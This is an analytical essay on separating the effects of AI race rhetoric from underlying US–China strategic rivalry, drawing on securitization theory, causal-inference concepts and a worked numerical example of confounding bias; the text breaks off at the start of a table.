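# How to separate the effects of security rhetoric from US–China rivalry in the AI race

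## The dispute over race rhetoric and US–China rivalry

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and for some years American politicians and technology companies have described the relationship as a race. Many researchers blame this language for military investment in AI, secrecy, and failed talks between Washington and Beijing. Others reply that the two countries were rivals well before either had an AI policy, and that the rivalry led to both the policies and the rhetoric.

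Events in 2025 and 2026 show why the question is hard. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with the sentence "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The introduction, which the president's national security adviser co-signed, likens the contest to the space race. Later chapters cover high-security data centres for the military and the intelligence agencies, stricter enforcement of export controls on chips, and ways to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

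Fourteen months later Donald Trump, who had said that the main thing in the AI race was beating China, met Xi Jinping in Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet by November, and to a communication channel for serious incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two points. It used the term "artificial intelligence", although according to the White House both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The agreement was limited. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, and Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, saw no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole.

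Policy had already departed from the slogan on the Action Plan's cover, "Winning the Race". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) pointed out that the administration had also decided to let Nvidia resume selling certain AI chips to China.

The US and China negotiated after a year of race rhetoric from the White House, which counts against the simple claim that such rhetoric prevents negotiation. But talks might have come sooner, or achieved more, without it. The agreement was also modest enough to be consistent with the view that the rivalry determines everything.

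### Securitization

The critics' account matches what international relations scholars call securitization, the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Ole Wæver coined the term in the 1990s and developed it with colleagues in what became known as the Copenhagen School.

Securitization begins with a securitizing move, a statement that presents an issue as an existential threat. The speaker names a danger and something it could destroy, which theorists call the referent object. This could be, for example, the state, its independence or a way of life. The move succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim. Depending on the measure, the audience may be legislators, officials, experts or voters. Their acceptance lets the speaker do things that ordinary politics would have blocked or slowed, such as taking emergency powers or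 making whole areas of research secret.

Race rhetoric, meaning public language that presents AI development as a contest with China that the United States must win (or the reverse), overlaps with securitizing moves but is not the same thing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects several of the many statements about AI that could count as securitizing moves, including Vice President Vance's warning in Paris about "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon and OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It also quotes Google, which wrote only of a "global AI competition" whose outcome policy would decide, a contest but hardly a threat to anybody's survival. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications along with policy documents, makes a similar distinction. It treats phrases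 like "AI race" and "AI competition" as milder than "AI arms race" or "AI cold war", which cast the other state as an external threat large enough to require exceptional measures.

In securitization theory, securitization succeeds when the audience is persuaded, whether or not the threat is real. A government can securitize a genuine danger, so showing that Washington securitized AI does not show that it imagined the rivalry. He and Heeks report some reasonable grounds for treating AI as a security matter: most of it has both civilian and military uses, digital technology is harder to contain than missiles, and armed forces are already paying for it.

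The audience's acceptance also needs its own evidence, and the literature can be too quick to infer it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) describes the American chip export controls of October 2022 as "successful securitization", in which the construction of a threat turned commercial supply chains into strategic choke points. That may be right, but a government that had already decided, for its own reasons, to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands would have issued the same controls without any speeches. The adoption of a measure is therefore consistent with both explanations. Later theorists, often grouped as the Paris School, find securitization in the routine work of agencies as well as in speeches, so someone who searches only speeches could miss it.

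### Strategic rivalry and the security dilemma

A strategic rivalry is a lasting relationship in which two states treat each other as competitors and possible military enemies, whatever they say about AI. The US–China rivalry is older than the AI race. He and Heeks date the US shift to 2011, when the Obama administration's "Pivot to Asia" began to move policy from economic engagement towards balancing against a rising China. The National Security Strategy of 2017 named China a "strategic competitor", and the Biden administration kept the substance of that judgement. The phrase "AI cold war" goes back only to a *Wired* article of October 2018.

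These dates suggest that US–China rivalry could have produced both the race rhetoric and the policies, since it existed before the rhetoric. They don't prove that it did, or that the rhetoric had no effect of its own once people began to use it.

Neorealists, who explain state behaviour by the distribution of power, see the US–China rivalry as the near-inevitable result of one power catching up with another. The popular version of this view is Graham Allison's "Thucydides trap", the claim that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace a dominant one. According to He and Heeks, prominent politicians in Washington have come to favour the idea, though other scholars have found flaws in how Allison chose the historical cases.

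A different mechanism, the security dilemma, needs no ambition on either side. Two states may each want only to be safe, but the steps one takes to protect itself look threatening to the other, which responds in kind and confirms the first state's fears. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar process as a snowball effect, in which American technology controls provoke an escalating Chinese response, the United States turns to harsher measures, and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

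Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI makes the problem worse than it was with older weapons. Governments cannot count AI as they can planes and missiles, and existing tests of what it can do are imprecise, so the two sides may well disagree about who is ahead. Some people also fear even a small lead by a rival because they believe the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could dominate the rest for good.

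Two governments could produce this spiral without any speeches, just by watching each other's chip factories. Rhetoric might matter when officials in one country have to decide what a move by the other means. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that the race narrative encourages policymakers to read even precautionary measures as offensive.

### Who holds what

The early case against race rhetoric was careful. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict, but granted that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

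Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later essay, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote. It concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) supplies the premise that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. On this argument, if China is not trying to win, America is preparing for a race that does not yet exist, and the rhetoric creates one when Beijing notices those preparations and decides to compete.

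There is evidence for the premise. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The initiative focuses on using AI across the economy. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but they warn that it may feel compelled to try if the race narrative takes hold. The two governments' plans of July 2025 also differ in tone. China's plan names no other country, as Just Security observed, while the American plan recommends testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

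These writers are not independent of one another, though, because the Transformer article rests on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues cite that paper too. The claim is also narrower than its title suggests, because a government can ignore superintelligence and still compete hard over AI. He and Heeks cite the Chinese military's shift towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare", a shift that Washington did not invent.

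Some argue that the rivalry is a real political conflict and that the rhetoric merely describes it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Washington and Beijing want incompatible world orders, and that each values AI for the power to shape the one it wants. They draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who held that arms races are about politics. If they are right, the rivalry is not a security dilemma, in which each side would relax if it could be sure of the other. Reassurance would not help, because the two states' aims conflict. This view also has support outside think tanks. When the Action Plan came out, The Hill found that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it.

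Dodge and Hochberg find the official language too soft. They complain that the Action Plan "lacks geopolitical perspective" and that the National Security Strategy of November 2025 dwelt on economics, whereas the first Trump administration treated China as a revisionist power. If their reading is fair, talk of an AI race and talk of China as an enemy did not rise together, so anyone who blames "the rhetoric" needs to specify which of the two they mean.

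Their account has trouble explaining why policy changed when it did. The rivalry has been fairly steady since 2017, so it cannot by itself explain why Washington tightened chip controls in 2022, later loosened them several times, and agreed to talk in 2026. Dodge and Hochberg do account for the talks, arguing that China will join an arms control arrangement only so far as it expects an advantage from it. Rivals have also always talked. Xiao points out that the United States and the Soviet Union set up hotlines at the height of the Cold War. A dialogue and an incident channel do not limit what either side may build, so they are consistent with Dodge and Hochberg's account.

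Some people between these two camps accept that the rivalry is real but object to the rhetoric. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that the competition with China and its risks are real, but that Washington has mistaken a long contest over who uses AI best for a sprint to a finish line. Graylin considers the mistake harmful because denying China chips speeds up its effort to make its own. (Graylin also says that neither country's July 2025 plan mentions the other, but the American plan does mention China.) Verity Harding, in the Cambridge anthology announced in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), thinks competition between nations over AI is inevitable but the arms-race framing is counterproductive. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Harding called the framing "a self-fulfilling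 prophecy". Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the same charge but also claims that the race began as fiction. Even Xiao comes close to Harding's and Graylin's position, complaining that the narrative "amplifies mistrust" in an already fragile relationship.

The case for the view that rhetoric amplifies the rivalry is that rivalry alone leaves many policy choices open. It may explain why Washington worries about Chinese AI, but not how much Washington spends or whether it will also discuss accidents with Beijing. Language that makes every concession look like defeat can influence those choices. The weakness of this view is that it can be made to fit almost any outcome. Its supporters can explain higher spending by saying that rhetoric amplified the rivalry, and resumed talks by saying that it didn't amplify the rivalry enough to matter. To be worth holding, the view needs to include an estimate of how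 much less spending or secrecy there would have been if the same two rivals had used cooler language.

### What hangs on the answer

Two of the disputed outcomes are military investment and secrecy. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence contractors were warning loudly about China. Xiao argues that racing makes governments less open and makes sharing information politically sensitive. Rendall and colleagues agree that racing promotes secrecy, but add that nothing yet resembles the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

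It is hardest to assign blame for failed talks. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a July 2025 conference in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a direct account of rhetoric doing harm, but it comes from one person and concerns a debate inside China rather than a negotiation. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists other kinds of obstacles, including commercial competition between the two countries' firms and disagreement over the role of the United Nations, and milder rhetoric would remove neither of these.

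What a government should do depends on which explanation is right. If rhetoric is the cause, changing it is easy and should help, and Harding's advice to policymakers to drop the arms-race analogy is sound. If the rivalry is the cause, softer language may change only how the same measures sound. Dodge and Hochberg take this second view and argue for denying China chips and the tools to make them, and for moving as fast as possible. Their policy could well start the race that Rendall and colleagues fear if they are wrong about what drives Beijing. But if they are right, a government that softened its language and waited for China to do the same could lose its lead and gain nothing in return.

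If the rhetoric only amplifies the rivalry, some remedies can be adopted before the rhetoric changes. Xiao recommends small practical steps, including a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. They agreed to this in September 2026, even though the US president had put beating China first.

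## Turning the dispute into a causal question

The claim that race rhetoric caused military spending, secrecy or failed talks is usually too vague to disprove. Transformer, for example, argues that the race narrative distorts debates about AI governance in both countries, crowds out useful policy and undermines cooperation. This may be true, but a sceptic would not know which speeches or decisions to check. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to specify whose words affected which audience, with what outcome, over what period, and compared with what alternative.

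### Making the claim specific

The effect of race rhetoric depends as much on the audience as on the speaker. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company needed billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. A study that only counted such statements would treat this one the same as one that persuaded its audience.

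The audience also has to control the outcome. Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Defense Department and the White House, not Congress, write the Pentagon's AI budget requests, so his testimony can explain the growth in those requests only if officials there heard it too.

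The choice of outcome can reverse the answer to whether race rhetoric prevents cooperation. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump played down that need and did not want to cede the American edge to China. The same month, his government agreed to the dialogue and incident channel with Beijing. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he was rejecting such calls by 2 October. Race rhetoric did not prevent the two governments from talking, but it may have prevented them from working together on safety.

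Treating 2022 to 2025 as a single period can lead to a similar mistake. The Biden administration issued its big package of chip export controls in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Someone who overlooks this order could easily attribute the controls to the alarm that followed ChatGPT.

The alternative is the part of a causal question that people most often leave out. If Wang had never mentioned China, he might have said nothing, or he might have argued for the same money on the ground that AI makes supply and maintenance cheaper. The effect of his words is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in one of these cases. That difference may be large compared with silence and small compared with the maintenance argument. A claim about the effect therefore has no definite meaning unless it names the alternative, and there are rules for choosing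 a fair one.

With the blanks filled in, the claim might be that between 2021 and 2024, warnings from defence technology executives that China was outspending the United States on AI led Pentagon and White House officials to request more money for military AI than they would have if the same executives had made their case without mentioning China. A researcher can say what evidence would show this to be false. It is also much narrower than the claim in most essays on the subject. Critics who blame race rhetoric for a whole political climate will need several claims of this size, and the evidence may support only some of them.

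### How rivalry, rhetoric and racing could fit together

Racing here means what states and firms do to get ahead, such as spending, restricting and concealing, not what they say. Rhetoric and racing have both increased since 2017. At least four causal structures would produce that pattern, and they imply different outcomes if the rhetoric decreased.

One possibility is that rivalry is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them move together. American officials learn of Chinese military plans, and their worry leads them both to give speeches and to ask for money. In 2019, Defence Secretary Mark Esper called on technology companies to work with the military and warned of China's ambitions. His department later asked for more AI money. The speech and the requests may both have come from worry about China. If so, and if the speech had no effect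 on the requests, a defence secretary who never mentioned China in public would have asked for just as much.

Rhetoric could instead be a mediator, meaning that rivalry produces the rhetoric and the rhetoric produces the policy. In a 2021 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. If the report persuaded officials who would otherwise have done less, its rhetoric was a mediator between the rivalry and the export controls of October 2022. But people from the commission may instead have brought the policy into government with them, in which case the published warning mattered less than their appointments. Wired traced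 the key work on the controls to several people, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, according to Transformer.

Rivalry can be a confounder and rhetoric a mediator at the same time, because the terms apply to different questions. When the question is how rhetoric affects policy, rivalry is a confounder because it influences both. When the question is how rivalry affects policy, rhetoric is a mediator because some of the effect passes through it. The common reply that "the rivalry produced both the policies and the words" is therefore equally compatible with the words having had no effect on policy and with their having had a large one.

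An amplifier strengthens the effect of another cause but does not produce the outcome alone. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American officials would have paid attention anyway, because China is a rival. Officials who had heard for years that AI was a race with one winner may have reacted more strongly as a result. The same warnings about a French model would presumably have had little effect. Unlike an ordinary cause, an amplifier has an effect that depends on how much rivalry there already is. Unlike a mediator, the rhetoric does not have to come from the rivalry. A company's lobbyists could supply it for their own reasons, and it would still amplify the effect of the rivalry. If rhetoric works this way, we could learn little about its effect in a calm year by studying a tense one.

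Finally, officials may decide on a policy first and find the rhetoric to justify it afterwards. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day that DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can hardly have prompted the decision. Yet David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that R1 showed the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind the order. Chip policy may follow the same pattern. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cites the contest with China as a reason to tighten export controls, while Nvidia and Sacks have cited it as a reason to relax them, so this rhetoric cannot explain why a government chose one policy over the other. Transformer describes the Trump administration as repurposing the Biden-era framing to justify a reversal.

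Security rhetoric might still explain why the government did not choose a third option, joint limits on what either country builds. Officials can use talk of winning to justify either denying China chips or selling them to China, but joint limits are harder to justify that way. Even a justification that comes too late to cause a decision can make it harder for the next president to undo.

Insincerity is a separate matter from timing. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. This is a strong causal claim, that the rhetoric works on its audience even though the speakers may not believe it. The claim is false as a general rule. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws relied heavily on arguments about China. Lawfare, an American publication on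 law and national security, quotes a lobbyist who said that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and an advertisement that warned against letting China "get the upper hand". The House passed the moratorium, but as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records, it did not become law.

### Feedback and other common causes

In all four structures, the rivalry comes before the rhetoric. In practice, rhetoric may also deepen the rivalry later, as Rendall and colleagues fear it will by pushing China to race. China's response can in turn influence American rhetoric. According to He and Heeks, Beijing condemns American limits on technology as a "cold war mentality" and promises to retaliate, and they think this probably makes the cold war narrative more popular.

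If rivalry and rhetoric reinforce each other, the question of which came first has no single answer. The rivalry of 2017 may have led to the rhetoric of 2018, which may have worsened the rivalry of 2020, and each side of the dispute can pick a starting year that suits it. Putting a date on each variable removes this ambiguity. For example, researchers can ask whether rhetoric between 2018 and 2020 raised military spending after 2020, given the rivalry as it stood in 2017.

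A capability shock could also drive both the rhetoric and the policies, as rivalry could. This is a sudden advance in what AI can do that changes how governments see its dangers or value. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Schmidt's commission reported the following year. After ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer, senior Biden officials became increasingly concerned about AGI. An impressive new model could lead a government to spend more on AI and talk more about China in the same month, even if nothing had changed between the US and China.

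Commercial competition could have the same effect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race to AGI is really between companies mostly based in the United States. If so, these companies would be building data centres quickly to beat one another, while pointing at China to get contracts and lighter regulation. Both the building and the rhetoric would increase, without either causing the other. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. The sums at stake are considerable, with Transformer's account mentioning Palantir contracts worth up to $10 billion. But even if the rhetoric had a commercial origin, it could still have had an effect, for example by persuading the Pentagon.

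Domestic politics is the best candidate explanation for the policy change in 2025. Trump's inauguration changed who was in charge, but the rivalry with China was much the same the week after as the week before. Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was close. Sacks defined victory as the world running on American technology, and by that definition it makes sense to sell more chips abroad. Elections also affect the amount of security rhetoric. Before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a campaign group that raised over $100 million and promised to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

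### An invented example with numbers

Some simple algebra shows how badly an analysis can go wrong when rivalry drives both rhetoric and racing. The numbers are invented. Let *R* be the level of rivalry in a given period, *S* the amount of race rhetoric and *Y* the amount of racing, and suppose that

*S* = *R* + *u*

*Y* = 0.8*R* + 0.2*S* + *v*

The term *u* covers everything else that strengthens or weakens rhetoric, such as an election, and *v* covers everything else that affects racing. Rivalry (*R*) has a variance of 1, *u* has a variance of 0.25, and *R*, *u* and *v* are independent of one another. The true effect of rhetoric is 0.2, so raising rhetoric by one unit without changing rivalry would increase racing by 0.2.

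In this world, one extra unit of rivalry raises racing by one unit, 0.8 directly and 0.2 through the rhetoric it produces. Rivalry is a confounder when we estimate the effect of rhetoric on racing, and rhetoric is a mediator of rivalry's effect. A government that silenced all race rhetoric would remove a fifth of rivalry's effect on racing.

Now suppose a researcher who knows none of this has data only on *S* and *Y*, and fits a straight line that predicts racing from rhetoric. The slope is the covariance of *S* and *Y* divided by the variance of *S*. The variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and the covariance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1.05, so the slope is 1.05 / 1.25 = 0.84, more than four times the true effect. The excess comes from rivalry. When rhetoric is one unit higher, rivalry is on average 0.8 units higher (1 / 1.25), which adds 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 units of racing.

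Researchers can control for rivalry by comparing periods with the same level of rivalry but different amounts of rhetoric. This gives the correct estimate, 0.2, if they measure rivalry (*R*) perfectly, but nobody has a perfect measure. Suppose a researcher has an index *M* = *R* + *e*, where the error *e* is independent of everything else and has a variance of 1, the same as rivalry's. Controlling for *M* lowers the estimate only to about 0.73.

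This happens because rhetoric tracks rivalry more closely than the index does. Both equal *R* plus noise, but the noise has a variance of 0.25 in *S* and 1 in *M*. The best linear prediction of *R* from *S* and *M* is 0.67*S* + 0.17*M*. So even with the index in the regression, each additional unit of rhetoric still predicts two thirds of a unit more rivalry, and the estimate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.67, or about 0.73.

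*Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) explains that adjusting for a noisy stand-in generally reduces the bias but cannot completely remove it. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) gives a formula for the remaining bias in a linear model like this one. It is the product of the confounder's effect on the outcome (0.8 here), the error variance of the stand-in (1) and a term that depends on how closely the stand-in and the supposed cause move together (0.67). That gives 0.53, the gap between 0.73 and 0.2. A researcher can calculate the third quantity from the data, but the first two have to come from judgement or outside evidence.

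The estimate improves slowly as the index gets better.

| What the researcher controls for | Estimated effect of rhetoric (true effect 0.20) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 |
| Index of rivalry, error variance 1 | 0.73 |
| Index of rivalry, error variance 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Index of rivalry, error variance 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Rivalry itself, without error | 0.20 |

If rhetoric had no effect, so that *Y* = 0.8*R* + *v*, the researcher would still estimate its effect at 0.64 without the index and 0.53 with the noisiest one. So a study that finds a strong link between race rhetoric and racing "after controlling for rivalry" is weak evidence that rhetoric causes racing unless it measures rivalry very accurately. But a sceptic who dismissed the whole 0.84 as confounding would miss a real effect of 0.2.

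Real data are worse than the data in this example. There are only ten yearly observations from 2017 to 2026. The example also relies on *u*, the part of rhetoric that varies for reasons unconnected with rivalry or racing, and such reasons are hard to find. Elections change the rhetoric, but they also change who sets the budget. Companies that buy advertisements about China also lobby for contracts in other ways.

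### Measuring rivalry too late

If rhetoric feeds back into rivalry, using the most recent figures for rivalry can hide a real effect of rhetoric, even when they come from the most accurate measure available.

Suppose rhetoric affects racing only by worsening relations. The later level of rivalry is *R₂* = *R* + 0.25*S* + *w*, where *w* is independent noise, and racing depends only on that later level, so *Y* = 0.8*R₂* + *v*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives 0.8*R* + 0.2*S* plus noise, the same equation as before, so the true effect of rhetoric is still 0.2. But a researcher who controls for *R₂*, even with a perfect measure, compares periods with the same later rivalry, and among those periods extra rhetoric makes no difference to racing. The researcher therefore estimates an effect of zero and attributes to rivalry alone the racing that rhetoric caused by making rivalry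 worse.

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this over-control bias and advises that it is almost always a bad idea to adjust for something the supposed cause may have affected. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the same rule of thumb to work from 1957.

The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Let the noise *w* be a capability shock, which worsens relations and also raises racing directly, so that *Y* = 0.8*R₂* + 0.4*w* + *v*. A researcher who controls for both earlier and later rivalry, and measures both perfectly, would find that rhetoric *reduces* racing by 0.1. If two periods began and ended with the same rivalry, the one with more rhetoric must have had a smaller shock, and so less of the racing that shocks produce. The researcher would wrongly attribute that shortfall to rhetoric, an error called collider bias.

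Leaving later rivalry out of the analysis is not always safe either. Difference-in-differences is a method that compares the change over time in a group exposed to some event with the change in a similar unexposed group. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) shows that leaving out a variable like rivalry works only if, without the event, that variable would not have influenced the outcome's path. Rivalry plainly might have, because relations between Washington and Beijing could have worsened after 2018 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as Taiwan, and that would have pushed up military spending whatever anyone said about a race.

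The best available compromise is to measure rivalry just before each burst of rhetoric and to look separately for other events that followed it. A study that uses a single average of US–China tension for 2017 to 2026 does neither.

### Whether rivalry and rhetoric can be separated at all

All of this assumes that rivalry and rhetoric are separate. Many securitization scholars would object that rivalry itself consists of discourse. Wæver compared speaking of security to betting, promising or naming a ship. Saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising, rather than the cause of a later promise. Similarly, two states are rivals partly because their officials describe each other as rivals in speeches, strategies and briefings, and act on that description. Philosophers call this relation constitution, as opposed to causation.

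The objection has some force against the evidence in this dispute. People who say that the rivalry is older than the AI race often cite the National Security Strategy of 2017. But that strategy is a text, written for an audience, that presents China as a danger, so by the usual definition it contains a securitizing move. If *R* consists of rhetoric, as *S* does, it may not make sense to ask what rhetoric does while rivalry stays constant. In the invented example, the variance of *u* would be zero, so rhetoric and rivalry would be perfectly correlated and no amount of data could separate their effects.

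Guzzini (2011), in *Securitization as a causal mechanism*, rejects the idea that securitization lies outside causal explanation. On Guzzini's reading, the Copenhagen School left causality to positivists, who look for general regularities between causes and effects, and so never made clear what its own theory explained. Guzzini argues that research on securitization already relies on causal mechanisms. A mechanism in this sense explains how something came about in a particular case, without implying that the same kind of speech will have the same result elsewhere. A later article, *The causal power of securitisation* (2017), argues similarly, using the example of Somali piracy, and treats discourse as one part of a "causal complex" rather than as a cause that works alone.

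On this account, a researcher could show how a commission's warning about China led to a regulation without claiming that such warnings usually do. Process tracing suits this task because it tests a causal claim within a single case by looking for the documents and events that each explanation predicts. This approach will not produce a number like 0.2. It also leaves open whether the regulation would have been adopted without the warning, which is what the two sides disagree about.

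A more direct reply to the objection from constitution is that AI-specific rhetoric can be separated in time from the general rivalry that came before it. According to He and Heeks, Washington turned towards balancing against China in 2011, and the phrase "AI cold war" did not appear until 2018. Even if the earlier rivalry consisted partly of rhetoric, that rhetoric was about trade, Taiwan and the South China Sea. We can take the rivalry as it stood at the start of 2017, including its rhetoric, and ask what talk of an AI race added to it.

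This reply is good enough for the question at hand, but it has two limits. First, Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The National Security Strategy came out the same year, so the clean interval ends earlier than the 2018 date suggests, and the two kinds of language developed together from then on. Second, the reply does not address the larger claim that decades of talk about a Chinese threat produced the rivalry. Someone who believes this can accept every finding about AI rhetoric and still say that earlier speeches caused the rivalry. Pointing to warships in the South China Sea will not refute this person, who will answer that the same warship means something different when it belongs to a rival rather than an ally.

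### The missing mechanisms

Even scholars who think words matter have complained that securitization theory does not explain how. *Securitization Forum* (2015), on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, addressed why Americans had largely ignored the theory. Goddard and Krebs, two American political scientists who draw on the theory in their own work, answered that it is presented as a causal account "but its mechanisms remain obscure". They wrote that speech acts in this literature often seem to be "magical incantations".

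Goddard and Krebs used China as an example. Neoconservatives and some realists had insisted for 25 years that conflict with China was inevitable, but for most of that time American politicians treated China as more of an opportunity than a threat. The warnings began to gain influence shortly before 2015. Since people had been making them all along, Goddard and Krebs concluded that language alone could not explain the change. This is evidence against giving rhetoric the main role. It fits the amplifier structure quite well, because the same words had little effect while rivalry was mild and more once it grew. It also supports the reply about timing, because the idea of a China threat was gaining ground in Washington before anyone there worried much about an AI race.

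Owen (2015) argues in *On the poor reception securitization theory has gotten in the U.S.* that a full explanation states both the conditions under which a cause has its effect and the mechanism that connects them. Owen thought securitization scholars were generally strong on mechanisms and weak on conditions. Goddard and Krebs had also found the conditions obscure, so they and Owen differ only about the mechanisms. The missing conditions matter for the dispute over AI because audiences may accept a warning when the other state really is threatening. If so, success in securitizing AI partly reflects the rivalry, which therefore still confounds estimates of the rhetoric's effect.

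Vuori (2015), in *Do we need a theory of securitization?*, replied that the critics were asking for the wrong thing. Vuori argued that the theory is about more than social mechanisms because it concerns the moment when an issue changes status, so that somebody gains or loses rights, responsibilities or authority. This is useful for choosing which outcome to study, since a new power to block chip sales is easier to identify and date than a general rise in fear. But it does not show whether a speech was needed to create that power, so the critics' complaint remains unanswered.

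Goddard and Krebs list some possible mechanisms, which would produce different evidence in the case of AI. Invoking security might trigger a gut reaction of fear. If so, experiments should find that people who read about a race with China become more willing to accept exceptional measures. Or it might use familiar images to persuade an audience that they need protection. In that case, officials who heard the argument should have changed their minds, and the papers they wrote before and after hearing it should show the change.

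Security rhetoric might also work by coercion, silencing opponents who still disagree. In 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", Transformer reported. Because Sanders had already spoken, any silencing effect would be on other legislators who saw the attack and stayed away from the next panel. Surveys and experiments on attitudes would miss this effect because those legislators' opinions would not have changed.

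## Measuring rhetoric, rivalry and racing separately

To find out what race rhetoric adds to an existing rivalry, a researcher has to measure the rhetoric, the rivalry and the racing separately, without counting any piece of evidence towards more than one. This is difficult because hostile statements can look like evidence of all three. For example, in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). One researcher could count this as race rhetoric, another as a sign of worsening relations, and a third as racing, since it concerns a government programme. It belongs with the rhetoric because it is a recommendation, and the programme would count as racing only once somebody funded it.

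A study becomes circular when it counts hostile statements as both rhetoric and rivalry. GDELT, a database that uses software to turn news reports into counts of events between countries, has a category for verbal conflict. If a rivalry score includes that category, a speech accusing China of stealing American AI research would raise it. Finding that the rhetoric and rivalry scores rise together would not show that rhetoric and rivalry are related, because the same speech counts toward both.

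Suppose an index of rivalry gives half its weight to warships, tariffs and other conduct, and half to hostile statements about AI. If the conduct and the statements were unrelated and varied by the same amount, the index would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the statements, where 1 is a perfect match.

Controlling for an index that mixes rivalry with rhetoric is worse than controlling for a noisy measure of rivalry. In the previous section's invented example, racing was *Y* = 0.8*R* + 0.2*S* + *v*, so each unit of rhetoric (*S*) raised racing by 0.2 at a given level of rivalry (*R*). Now let the index be *M* = 0.5*R* + 0.5*S*. Then *R* = 2*M* − *S*, so *Y* = 1.6*M* − 0.6*S* + *v*, and a researcher who controls for *M* would conclude that each unit of rhetoric reduces racing by 0.6. If two periods have the same index score, the one with more rhetoric must have had less real rivalry,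 and the researcher mistakes the effect of the milder rivalry for an effect of rhetoric.

### Scoring the rhetoric

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure American security language about AI directly. They chose 25 texts, which they call speech acts, from government bodies, from scientific organisations and prominent experts, and from CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, some drawn from securitization theory and others added after a first reading. They used "security" most often (1,367 times), followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659) and "militarization" (575). They used "regulation" 457 times, "threat" 383 times and "adversary" 255 times.

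They used the codes mainly to separate threat-based from risk-based language, a distinction they adapted from research on how governments talk about climate change.

| Language | What it describes | What it calls for | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
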